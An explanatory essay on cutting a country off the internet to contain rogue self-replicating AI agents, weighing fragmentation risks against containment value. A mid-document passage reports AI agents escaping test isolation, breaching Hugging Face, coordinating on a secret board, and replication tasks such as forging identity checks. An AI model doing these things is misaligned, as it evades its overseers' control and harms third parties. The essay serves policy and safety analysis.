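# Cutting a country off the internet to contain rogue AI: the risk of fragmenting the network

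## What it means to cut a country off, and why rogue AI raises the question

Cutting a country off the internet means severing most of the links that carry data between its networks and the rest of the world's. Governments do this to their own populations fairly often. The idea of doing it to another country against its government's will is much rarer. It drew wide attention in 2022, when Ukraine asked the body that coordinates internet names to remove Russia's domains.

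People who plan for AI emergencies have since come close to the same idea for a different purpose. They want to contain rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that run outside anyone's control and can copy themselves to new computers. Some copies might run in a haven state, a country whose government could not or would not remove them. Other governments might then isolate that country to stop the copies from spreading. This might work, at least for a while. The disconnection might also have a precedent effect, changing what states later do or feel entitled to do. Governments that like shutdowns could cite it as a respectable example, and governments worried about being cut off would have a reason to build networks that nobody outside could switch off. The size of the benefit and the damage depends a good deal on what outsiders can actually cut.

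### How a country connects

The internet is a collection of separately run networks, so no single cable or switch joins a country to it. Each network, called an autonomous system, is a set of routers under one operator, such as an internet provider, university, company or ministry. A large country contains thousands of them. In *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges*, Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna (2022) used registry records to sort networks by nationality and found routes to 3,749 Russian ones at a single internet exchange in Australia. But a network registered in one country can have machines anywhere in the world, as Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016) explain in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum. A list of "Russian" networks would therefore include some computers abroad and miss some foreign-run computers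 inside Russia.

Routers at the edges of these networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces the addresses that others can reach through it. Its neighbours pass the announcement on, and every router chooses a path from the announcements it has received, usually the shortest. When a path disappears, routers choose another if one exists. The system relies largely on trust, so a network can announce addresses it does not hold, by mistake or on purpose, and cause traffic meant for those addresses to be lost. Signed records in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) let operators check who may announce which addresses.

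Networks connect on commercial terms that they negotiate with each other. A small provider usually buys transit, paying a larger network (a transit provider) to carry its traffic to the whole internet. Two networks of similar size may instead peer, exchanging traffic between their own customers, typically without payment. Many peer at internet exchange points, where lots of networks connect at once. Trusin and colleagues cite an estimate that a network connected to only ten exchange points can reach 56% of all autonomous systems.

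The internet's names and addresses need some central coordination. The domain name system translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The root zone, at the top of that system, lists where to find .com, .fr, .ru and every other top-level domain. ICANN, a non-profit body, coordinates the root zone and allocates blocks of addresses to five regional internet registries, which pass them on to networks. RIPE NCC is the registry for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments share decisions about names and addresses, and none of them has sole charge. This is called multistakeholder governance.

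### Following one message out

Suppose a student in the haven state opens a web page on a server abroad. Her computer first needs the server's address, so it queries a resolver, a machine that looks up names, starting from the root zone if necessary. ICANN has little control over this step. It could delete the country's own top-level domain, and people everywhere would then have trouble reaching sites under that domain, but the student could still look up the foreign name. Resolvers can also keep their own copy of the root zone. And software that already has a numerical address needs no name at all, which matters more for AI agents than for students.

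Her request then goes to her provider, on to a national carrier, and across the border, where outsiders have real power over the connection. The foreign transit provider can end its contract with the carrier, an exchange point can expel the carrier, and whoever runs the cable or satellite link can shut it down. A foreign government usually operates none of this equipment, but it can order any of these companies within its jurisdiction to act.

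The reply can get back to her only if foreign networks accept announcements of the country's addresses, and they can refuse. Those networks and the server she is trying to reach can also filter out packets by source address, as ordinary firewalls do. A regional registry could cancel its record of who holds the country's addresses, but registries carry no traffic, so the cancellation would have an effect only if network operators acted on it.

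So the people who can stop the message are mostly companies, and each controls only its own part of the path. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Cogent and Lumen, two of the largest transit providers, stopped selling to Russian internet providers, and the London exchange expelled Rostelecom and Megafon, the country's biggest. Trusin and colleagues compared routes at five exchanges before the war and two months into it. On average, each exchange had lost about 11% of its Russian networks, but new ones had appeared and the total had risen. Rostelecom and Megafon had carried little or no traffic through London anyway. The study covers open peering at exchanges and leaves out private transit contracts, so it cannot show how much slower or more expensive Russia's connections became. It does show that Russia remained reachable after a few large companies withdrew.

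### Shutdowns at home and disconnections from outside

Most cuts in service come from the affected area's own government. In *The Great Disconnect*, a 2019 feature in the data-centre trade magazine DCD, Cloudflare's technology chief said deliberate shutdowns were so regular that the company's staff tracked them in an internal chat room. The Democratic Republic of Congo had shut its internet down for 20 days. The Software Freedom Law Center in India had counted roughly 350 shutdowns there since 2012, including 134 in 2018. Most cuts of this kind last no more than 72 hours and affect a state or a smaller area. The extreme case was Kashmir, where the Indian government cut internet, mobile and landline service to about eight million people from August 2019.

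A government that shuts down its own internet can use its police, licensing office and courts to compel the operators. It can limit the shutdown to one district, keep the banks connected, and restore service when it likes. It also has some basis in international law, because the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union lets states stop private communications that appear dangerous to their security.

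Outsiders who impose a disconnection cannot cut that precisely. They control only their own ends of the links, so they cut at the border, and people inside the country cannot reopen those links. Domestic traffic can continue, though. For example, when Estonia closed itself off from abroad in 2007 during attacks on its government, banks and media, people lost CNN and the BBC but could still use Estonian services. Domestic traffic would also continue in a haven state, so any AI agents on its computers could keep copying themselves from one domestic machine to another.

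Drake and colleagues distinguish installing a firewall to separate oneself from others, which they call benign, from blocking the communications of people who have not agreed to it, which they call a "malign act of forced separation". An imposed disconnection fits both descriptions. The internet's designers never meant to oblige any device to accept a packet, so each foreign network that refuses the haven state's traffic is exercising an ordinary freedom. But when enough networks refuse at once, the people of the haven state lose the internet without their consent. Supporters of disconnection will emphasize the networks' freedom to refuse, and opponents will emphasize the lack of consent.

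### Which kind of fragmentation

Internet fragmentation is the division of the internet into parts that cannot freely exchange traffic or that run on incompatible systems. Journalists often call this the splinternet. The word can mislead, because the internet has always consisted of thousands of separate networks, as the European Parliamentary Research Service noted in *'Splinternets'* (2022). The internet is fragmented when those networks no longer work together.

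Drake and colleagues list 28 examples of fragmentation and sort them by where they arise. Technical fragmentation comes from conditions in the infrastructure that keep systems from exchanging data fully or consistently. Governmental fragmentation comes from state policies that restrict how people use the internet to create, distribute or reach information, and commercial fragmentation comes from business practices that do the same. Nocetti (2024), in a study of how major powers may speed up fragmentation, still used technical, (geo)political and commercial kinds. The outcomes that people fear from cutting off a haven state fit into these categories as follows.

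| Outcome | Kind |
|---|---|
| Governments order carriers to cut the haven state off | Governmental |
| Carriers cut it off by their own choice | Commercial |
| Other governments cite the case for shutdowns at home | Governmental |
| States adopt sovereign routing, keeping traffic on networks they control | Governmental, with changes to the infrastructure |
| States set up an alternate root, a rival to the accepted root zone | Technical, even with governments behind it |
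| States leave ICANN and the registries for other bodies | A split in governance, outside the three kinds |

The top two rows describe nearly the same event, and a user in the haven state could not tell them apart. But they would set different precedents for other governments, which can imitate a state order because it is an act of policy. A company's refusal to sell is a business decision, so its value as a precedent is less obvious.

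An alternate root counts as technical fragmentation because the same name can lead to different servers under different roots, and a user may land on an impostor without knowing it. Experiments with rival roots have mostly failed because users had to install extra software or operators had to reconfigure their resolvers. Drake and colleagues still thought a root with serious government backing would arguably be "the mother of all fragmentations".

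Their scheme has no good place for the bottom row, because states can quarrel over who coordinates names and numbers while every packet still arrives. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which grew out of a United Nations summit, ran a policy network on fragmentation. The network's 2022 draft framework fills the gap by listing fragmentation of governance and coordination separately from fragmentation of the technical layer and of the user's experience.

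### How agents could come to need a haven

For this scenario to happen, an AI system first has to get money or computers. It then has to copy its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, to a machine its developer does not control, get the copy running there, and keep it running while people look for it. These four steps are the domains of *RepliBench*, a set of 86 test tasks for measuring whether AI agents can replicate on their own.

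The obvious remedy is to find the machines and turn them off, which is fairly simple if the copies sit in a few data centres and the local authorities cooperate. In a haven state, that cooperation is missing. The government might be too weak to search its own networks, might find the agents useful, or might deny that they are there. Other states could then press the government, attack the machines, or cut the country's links to the rest of the world. Cutting the links is a form of containment, which means stopping the agents from spreading or coordinating and leaving their eradication for later.

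In published tests, AI models are still some way from having the required skills but are improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results on 11 of *RepliBench*'s 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. One task, according to the institute, is to fool an identity check with a generated selfie and a matching photograph of a forged document. Another is to set up copies across a network of machines and test whether a copy can do the same.

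Those percentages come from simplified versions of the real tasks, and the Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without detection. The models did best at getting money and computers. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there, which a haven would make easier. The Institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, also found serious obstacles, including the models' trouble keeping track of context over long tasks. But the Institute's figures only cover models released by October 2025, and models were improving fast enough for a year to make a large difference.

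In July 2026, AI models showed a different skill, escaping containment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

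This is still some way from a rogue AI population with a refuge abroad. OpenAI set up the tests itself and reduced the models' safeguards for them. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents were trying to get the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The outside review is also limited, because OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July.

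A smaller case followed within weeks. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that agents in its cyber tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. The attempts failed and, as far as the Institute knows, harmed nobody. The two incidents show that an escape from a test environment is an ordinary engineering failure, which careful organisations have now let happen. It is still unclear whether an escaped system could survive for long, and no government has yet had to decide whether to shelter one.

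### Where the literature stands

Several papers on AI emergencies come close to the question of cutting off a country. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) includes national network segmentation and cross-border "infrastructure decoupling" among the measures for severe incidents. He observes that an incident spreading across borders will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty, but sets the geopolitical implications aside as beyond his scope. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers shutting down the whole global internet rather than one country's connection. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list emergency measures ranging from tracing a rogue system by its internet address to shutting down parts of the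 electrical grid, but do not include isolating a country's network. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, report on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

People who study internet governance know how disconnection works and what it does to the network, but they have thought about it mainly in terms of war, censorship and rivalry between states, rather than rogue AI. Nocetti, for example, says the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine are feeding current fears. Research on internet governance provides the best available evidence on how governments and operators behave when someone proposes to cut a country off.

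Sanctions are only a partial precedent for containing rogue AI. A sanction can succeed by making a country's connections slow, expensive and unreliable, but containment has to close every working path out of the country, because a program needs only one to copy itself abroad.

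## The case that cutting off a country would fragment the internet

The fullest case against cutting off a country dates from early 2022, when Ukraine asked for Russia's removal from the internet's shared systems of names and addresses. Opponents said that most of the damage would come later, in other countries, and that a good motive would not prevent it. They were arguing about a war, so some of their arguments may not apply to a haven state.

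### Ukraine's requests and the refusals

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN. Fedorov (2022) blamed Russian propaganda websites for making the invasion's crimes possible and asked ICANN to do three things: revoke the top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su; help revoke the certificates that let browsers verify websites under those domains and encrypt connections to them; and shut down four root servers, machines that answer queries about the root zone, in Moscow and St Petersburg. In a second letter, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine made the same requests to RIPE NCC and also asked it to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their internet addresses. Fedorov expected these steps to send people to more reliable information under other domains.

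Campbell and Gahnberg's *Impact of Ukraine's Requests to Block Russia's Access to the Internet* (2022) goes through the requests one by one. It was written for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The paper describes what would have happened if someone had acted on the requests, and does not cover who had the authority to do so.

| Request | Who controls it | Likely effect |
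|---|---|---|
| Remove the Russian domains from the root zone | ICANN, whose policies do not let it act alone | Russian names stop working, and workarounds give users conflicting versions of the domain system |
| Revoke website certificates | The outside organisations that issue them | Most browsers block the sites, and some users get into the habit of overriding warnings |
| Shut down root servers in Russia | The servers' operators | Some lookups take a little longer |
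| Withdraw Russian members' addresses | RIPE NCC, whose policies do not let it act alone | Traffic continues at first, but two networks may later use the same addresses |

The last request, for RIPE NCC to cancel its records of Russian providers' addresses, worried them most. A provider's routers would go on using its addresses after the record was cancelled, and another network might start announcing the same ones. Some operators would recognise the Russian provider and others the newcomer, so where a message ended up would depend on where it started. No protocol exists for resolving that kind of conflict across the whole internet. The Russian networks would also lose their signed RPKI records, and operators elsewhere who still wanted to reach them might turn off RPKI checking altogether, which would leave everyone less protected against false route announcements.

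RIPE NCC's board had already resolved on 28 February that wars and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate. The board argued that neutrality allows people to trust the registry's data as authoritative. On the registry's mailing list, Niels (2022), in *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*, called the claim of neutrality "underdeveloped (and frankly underwhelming)".

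Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused Ukraine's requests on 2 March. His reply (Marby, 2022), reproduced in full in Zournas's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia* (2022), gave reasons that had little to do with Russia. For country domains, ICANN mainly checks requests that come from authorised people inside the country. Marby wrote that the system could not work if ICANN acted on one country's requests about another, and that such a change would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in it. He added that ICANN's mission did not include punishment, "regardless of the provocations".

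On 10 March, RIPE NCC turned down the request to withdraw the addresses. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, wrote that the registry had no mandate to do this under its members' policies or Dutch law. He predicted that withdrawing the addresses would do little to Russian traffic at first but could damage the coordination that keeps the internet stable everywhere (RIPE NCC, 2022). He added that operators use the registry to find out where traffic comes from. Deleting the Russian entries would therefore make it harder for them to decide whom to block, which is an important problem for containment.

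The refusals were consistent with earlier practice. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* reported that neither ICANN nor the US Department of Commerce had revoked a country's domain during the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, the former Yugoslavia, Libya or Sudan. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* reported that people in the domain industry mostly approved, but Data Center Dynamics' *Ukraine invasion brings internet governance neutrality question into focus* noted that some critics saw neutrality itself as an implicit political stance.

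### How governments came to protect Russia's access

While the coordinating bodies were refusing, Cogent, Lumen and the London exchange cut off Russian networks between 4 and 11 March. The exchange reportedly did so to comply with sanctions on particular people and companies. The Internet Society's *The Impact of Efforts to Disconnect Russia from the Internet* (2022) treats the withdrawals as unintended consequences of sanctions. CIRA, which runs Canada's .ca domain, called actions like Cogent's well-intentioned but "an assault" on efforts to keep the internet open.

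On 10 March, 43 civil-society organisations, including Human Rights Watch, the Wikimedia Foundation and Digital Rights Kashmir, wrote to President Biden. Their letter, published by the digital-rights group Access Now (2022), condemned the invasion. It warned that cutting Russians off would isolate the people organising against the war and force users onto Russian services, which the authorities control and monitor. The signatories thought this would "inadvertently speed up" the Kremlin's plan for a "sovereign internet" under its complete control. They asked the US Treasury for a general licence, which lets companies provide services that sanctions would otherwise forbid. The Treasury had set a precedent by allowing personal communications under its sanctions on Iran, Cuba and Syria. *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains* (Murphy, 2022) reported that 36 technology-policy veterans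 proposed a middle course on the same day, a shared blocklist of sanctioned domains and addresses.

The campaigners got most of what they asked for. On 6 April, the White House's *United States, G7 and EU Impose Severe and Immediate Costs on Russia* (2022) announced new sanctions and a commitment to exempt food, medicine and the telecommunications services that give Russians access to the internet. The Treasury issued General License 25 the next day. The Internet Society described the exemption as a joint commitment by the United States, the EU and the G7, but the allies did not put it into law at the same time. In late May, a coalition was still asking Britain, a G7 member, for an equivalent licence, in a letter published as ARTICLE 19's *UK sanctions and Internet access in Russia and Belarus* (2022).

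OFAC's *Are transactions related to telecommunications and certain internet-based communications* (2022), a Treasury explanation updated in October 2024, says that the American exemption's successor, General License 25G, still authorised communications with Russia while excluding named organisations such as state broadcasters. The EU also added an exemption for electronic communications. So governments imposing some of the heaviest sanctions in history decided to leave Russia's internet access in place.

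### The Internet Society's argument

The Internet Society opposed disconnecting Russia in any form. Two days after Ukraine's letter to ICANN, the society's chief executive at the time wrote in *Why the World Must Resist Calls to Undermine the Internet* (Sullivan, 2022) that disconnecting somebody else's country is no more acceptable than a government disconnecting its own people. He also described how one disconnection could fragment the internet. Once large operators showed that they can refuse traffic on political grounds, governments would start regulating which networks may connect to which. Each country would end up behind a national gateway, and the internet would become a set of state-run networks joined by treaties and rules.

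Disconnecting a country "legitimizes a dangerous playbook" that other regimes could use to control access in future conflicts, according to the Internet Society's *People in War or Crisis Need the Internet More Than Ever* (2023). It would also undermine trust in the bodies that coordinate names and addresses, which have authority only as long as people accept them as neutral. The effects "may be irreversible".

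The claim that the damage would be irreversible has the least evidence behind it. Campbell and Gahnberg concede that an act such as deleting a domain could be undone, but argue that the precedent would remain. Nobody has cut off a large, well-connected country in this way, so there is no aftermath to study. The events of 2022 suggest that governments can change direction, since a month after Cogent's withdrawal they were protecting the access that their own sanctions had put at risk. The Internet Society could answer that this happened because ICANN and RIPE NCC had refused to disconnect Russia and campaigners had objected, and that there would have been less access left to protect if Russia had already been cut off.

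Sullivan also doubted that a complete disconnection was possible. He thought some networks would always carry Russian traffic, and that communications from networks under the government's control would almost certainly get out, probably with their origins better hidden. This fits the rest of his argument, because governments would learn from an attempt even if it failed. But it makes disconnection look like a worse way to contain AI agents, because a partial cut could set the same precedent as a complete one.

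### Four ways a precedent could work

The Internet Society's warnings run together several different processes, which could occur separately and would leave different evidence behind.

Other governments might cite the disconnection to justify their own shutdowns. If the large carriers had cut Russia off in 2022 to stop its propaganda, a government facing mass protests could later have closed its own foreign links, said it was stopping foreign disinformation, and reminded ambassadors who complained that their countries had done the same to Russia. The ambassadors would have had a weaker answer, particularly if their governments had signed the *Declaration for the Future of the Internet*, whose partners pledge to resist efforts to splinter the network. A speech citing the precedent would be poor evidence that it caused a shutdown, since a government that has already decided on one will use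 any available excuse. The number and length of shutdowns would be better evidence. If they followed their earlier trend after a disconnection, and officials kept giving the same reasons, the precedent probably had little effect.

To cut a country off quickly, governments need a list of its networks, a legal power to order carriers to block them, and a way to check that carriers obey. These tools might outlast the emergency. Using them a second time would be easier, and governments might do so for a weaker reason. RIPE NCC, an internet address registry, has experienced a small version of this. In 2012 it confirmed with the Dutch authorities that sanctions on whole countries did not cover the registration of internet addresses. In 2020, according to RIPE NCC's (2022) survey of its sanctions work, the Dutch foreign ministry decided that addresses were economic resources. Although the registry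 disagreed, it had to freeze the registrations of anyone on the EU's financial sanctions lists. Its first report on the freezes listed two members, one in Syria and one in Iran, according to CENTR, the association of European domain registries.

Pressure to use the rule more widely came after the invasion. From September 2022, the European Commission repeatedly asked the Netherlands whether sanctions required it to block internet providers in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, and the Dutch eventually said no (NL Times, *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic*). Dutch officials also confirmed that the EU's communications exemption covered internet addresses (RIPE NCC, *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*). The practice RIPE NCC (2026) describes in its report for the third quarter of 2026 is still fairly limited.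 It freezes a sanctioned holder's registration, so the holder cannot acquire or transfer addresses but can keep using the ones it has. It treats holders who do not cooperate with its checks as though they were sanctioned.

The procedure stayed in place and officials tried to extend it, but after six years it has not become a way of disconnecting anyone. More cases like this would count against the fear about leftover tools, as would emergency powers that expired on schedule and were never revived.

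Targets and bystanders might prepare for the next disconnection. A government on bad terms with those that carried out the first one might see another state lose most of its links within days. It could then make providers keep a domestic copy of the root zone, send local traffic through state-controlled exchanges, and buy less transit from companies in hostile countries. After ten years of this, the country could survive a disconnection from outside. Its government could also shut off the outside world with less harm at home, because banks and hospitals would no longer depend on foreign connections. The Internet Society's *US, EU, and G7 Commitment Will Slow the Splinternet* (2022) reports that people around the world already feared their country might be the next target.

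Russia is the obvious case to examine, but it is hard to interpret. Its network has become more isolated since 2022, and Internet Society researchers have pointed to more than 130 Russian domains that were unreachable from almost anywhere abroad. But by Sullivan's account, Russia had been trying to build the ability to disconnect itself for over a decade before Ukraine made its requests. A better test would be whether a country with no such plans began making them soon after another country was disconnected. If bystanders' laws and spending stayed on their earlier course, this mechanism would look weak. The 2022 requests may also have frightened governments enough by themselves, in which case some of the harm has already been done and an actual disconnection would add less.

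Neutral bodies might lose their claim to neutrality. If ICANN deleted one country's domain at another's request, a state in a border dispute could ask it to do the same to its opponent, citing atrocities. ICANN could no longer reply that it lacks the authority, so it would have to judge the dispute. The loser would accuse ICANN of taking sides and could argue for giving its job to an organisation of governments. Campbell and Gahnberg noted in 2022 that some governments were already calling for this. If states and operators kept using the root zone and the registries as before, despite such an exception, neutrality would have mattered less than its defenders believe. RIPE NCC's sanctions freezes are already a mild exception, so falling confidence among its members would be an early sign of trouble.

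### How much of this applies to rogue AI

In 2022, people who opposed disconnecting Russia mostly objected to it as a punishment. Marby refused to take "punitive actions", and the civil-society groups complained that a disconnection would hurt Russians who opposed the war, who might have been allies. An expert quoted in KTVZ's *Ukraine wants Russia to be severed from the global internet* said that it would affect everyone in Russia but have no real effect on the military or the government.

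Containment targets programs, so it could work even if nobody in the disconnected country changed their mind. Rogue AI agents would also threaten countries that usually oppose each other, so governments that would never have joined a boycott of Russia might join a containment effort. The Internet Society did say that politicising connectivity threatens the internet "regardless of the reason", which is the nearest it came to covering this case. But stopping software from spreading is not as clearly a political use of the network as punishing an invader. Ordinary people in the disconnected country would still lose their access, and that objection is as strong as it was in 2022.

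Governments could still cite the disconnection as a precedent, and containment might give them a better excuse than punishment would. A president who wants to silence protesters could say he is protecting the public from rogue agents on his own networks, a claim outsiders would find hard to check. That would help him more than pointing out that other countries once punished an aggressor. Fewer governments could make the claim convincingly if the coalition published its technical evidence and let independent experts examine it, because later claims would have a standard to meet.

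The problem of leftover tools applies almost unchanged to AI containment, since a list of a country's networks is equally useful whatever the reason for compiling it. The problem may even be worse, because containment cannot tolerate leaks the way sanctions can, and so needs faster and more complete tools than anyone needed for Russia. A serious containment effort would require roughly what Sullivan fears, which is rules that control connections between networks "in real time."

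Whether other states would prepare depends partly on whether they believe the coalition's stated motive. The Internet Society and its allies would probably reply that a target will not believe it, which seems right for a haven state that denies having any agents on its networks. Motives were unclear even in 2022, when Cogent gave several reasons for leaving Russia and the Internet Society complained that companies' statements were too vague to show which sanctions had applied. A government that distrusts the coalition will base its plans more on what the coalition can do than on its stated reasons.

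Even governments that believe the coalition have reason to worry, because agents might settle on their networks too and they might be too weak to remove them. But they could prepare by getting better at finding and removing rogue agents, which would not be an option if the coalition disconnected countries as punishment. If the coalition offered to help with that and promised to restore a country's links once the agents were gone, governments might put some of their preparation into keeping their networks clean instead of walling them off. This would not persuade a government that regards the whole emergency as a pretext.

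The threat to neutral bodies is the easiest to avoid, because a coalition could leave them out of a cutoff. The Internet Society's own comparison found that refusing to carry Russian traffic would damage the internet's infrastructure and routing system, but only the requests to ICANN and RIPE NCC would also damage the shared system of names and addresses. Those requests would do little to contain AI agents anyway, since neither body carries traffic. ICANN would also have the same reasons to refuse as in 2022, because Marby's answer rested on its lack of authority, not on the merits of Ukraine's cause. Holen's practical point would be stronger in an AI emergency, because operators trying to block a haven state would need the neutral registry's accurate record of which addresses belong to it.

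## The case for cutting off a country in an emergency, and how much it would contain

ICANN and RIPE NCC did not endanger anyone else's network when they refused Ukraine's requests in 2022, but refusing a request in an AI emergency might. If rogue agents in a haven state kept copying themselves abroad, governments that left its links open could soon face a much larger outbreak. Fighting a worldwide outbreak would probably damage the internet more than losing one country would.

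### Why isolation might be the least bad option

Supporters of isolation can argue that the alternatives are worse. In his paper for RAND, Vermeer considered whether the United States could stop a rogue AI by detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse would destroy the electronics the AI ran on. He thought this option very unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. Other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate, and it could cripple the computers and power grids that people would need to fight the AI. He also considered shutting down the whole internet, which would disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of critical infrastructure worldwide.

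Isolating one country looks mild in comparison. It involves no explosives, the coalition could undo it in stages, and everyone outside the haven state would stay online, so the coalition could still use the internet to organise its response. Supporters could even argue that it protects the global internet, since a government that refuses to cut off one country in the first week might have to choose between a global shutdown and an uncontrolled outbreak a few months later.

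The threat of disconnection might be enough to make a government act. If it tolerated rogue agents because it found them useful, it would have to weigh that against losing most of its foreign connections. If it gave in, no country would be cut off and other governments would have less of a precedent to cite, although the coalition's lists of networks and legal powers would still exist. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument about the AI itself. An AI that expects people to contain it might be less likely to try to seize power, because its plan would be harder to carry out. He adds that the threat works only if it is credible, and that leaders may not carry it out unless they have prepared for the damage to food, medicine and power supplies. The same seems true of a threat against a state.

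This argument assumes that isolation would actually contain the agents. Sometimes it would, and sometimes it would do almost nothing.

### Where disconnection fits in an emergency plan

Gruetzemacher has the most developed framework for deciding how drastic a response should be. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. His response plans cover only the extremely costly cases, because when regaining control is impossible, the only useful work is making that situation less likely in advance.

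He divides those cases by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally works against human control. In an accidental one, many AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise, or people come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot turn it off. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that governments and companies set up beforehand and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. Because an adversary adapts, he recommends responding to one with deliberate, escalating steps, and at each step the authorities keep the measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone.

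He then sorts the measures into three classes by severity.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools to counter the rogue system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing power |
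| 2: widespread emergency shutdowns | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cross-border infrastructure decoupling |

Class 0 covers measures up to the disruption of a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects that incidents beyond this would need a much larger response, because they would probably involve many cooperating or scattered copies of the AI, so shutting down two or three data centres would rarely be enough. To limit overreaction, he suggests that authorities use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

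Cutting off a haven state does not fit neatly into this table. Agents that copy themselves abroad and resist removal are adversaries, so the left-hand column applies, and the nearest measure there is network segmentation or shutdown. Cross-border decoupling more closely resembles an imposed disconnection, but it appears in the column for accidents. Gruetzemacher designed it for cooperating governments facing a shared accident, who would work out "pre-negotiated protocols" together, and a haven state has agreed to none. He sets aside the geopolitics of using it on a government that isn't cooperating.

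Gruetzemacher says that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control, and that the authorities would have to check this assumption in an adversarial case. In a haven state, the assumption is false for the most important machines, so the coalition can limit where the agents' traffic goes but cannot turn the agents off.

He also requires containment to come before "threat neutralization", the elimination of the rogue system. Containment succeeds when the system can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. If the authorities then relax their measures without eliminating it, they are roughly back where they started. This order makes sense in an emergency, but it assumes that someone can eliminate the system after it is contained. In a haven state, the government with access to the machines cannot or will not do so.

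His framework also does not cover how to detect agents in a country, count them, or verify that they have gone. He also lists the lack of discussion of international coordination among the paper's most significant limitations. The framework is a proposed structure for planning, and nobody has tested it in a real incident.

### Proposals that work on chips and companies

Governments could also act on the equipment AI needs instead of on networks. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare five plans for halting dangerous AI development that all rely on controlling computing power. One is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think a state might impose it unilaterally as a last resort, and that this possibility could push its rivals to cooperate. Another plan, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on states threatening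 to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects.

These plans address states that refuse to cooperate, but mostly those that are building dangerous AI themselves. A haven state might not have built any, and the agents may need only the chips it already has. Stopping new chip shipments would slow the agents' growth over months or years, which is too late to contain an outbreak.

The coalition could still track chips to learn how much suitable hardware the haven state has, and so how many agents it could support. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacles to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Chips that report their own location are much further off.

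Their main plans are for calmer times, but an appendix deals with emergencies. They think shutting down a rogue AI would be relatively straightforward if it were confined to data centres, but doubt anyone could do it if the AI had spread to personal computers. They also suggest ways to slow its spread, such as having cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms check who their customers are, fixing security weaknesses in advance, and asking the public not to help rogue AI systems. Governments could take these measures on their own territory without disconnecting anybody, and the measures would also make cutting off a country more effective.

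The 2026 proposals in the United States focus on companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu co-introduced, is part of a bipartisan effort to make technology companies build an off switch into their AI systems, according to *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece that opposes it. Companies are also working on similar measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after the Hugging Face incident, but that powerful AI systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers.

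A kill switch is most useful before a rogue AI reaches a haven, meaning a country whose government will not help stop it. While an agent is still on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it without consulting a foreign government. Once a copy is running on someone else's machine in a haven, an American law that binds American companies may not reach it. Kill switches could therefore make the haven problem rarer, but they would not solve it.

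### What shutting down the whole internet would achieve

Vermeer gives the closest technical analysis of using disconnection against a rogue AI, but he studied the whole internet rather than a single country. He wanted options with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He therefore excluded localised measures such as network segmentation, although he thought they were probably critical parts of an overall strategy. He also considered only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI threatened a catastrophe and had already spread around the world or soon would.

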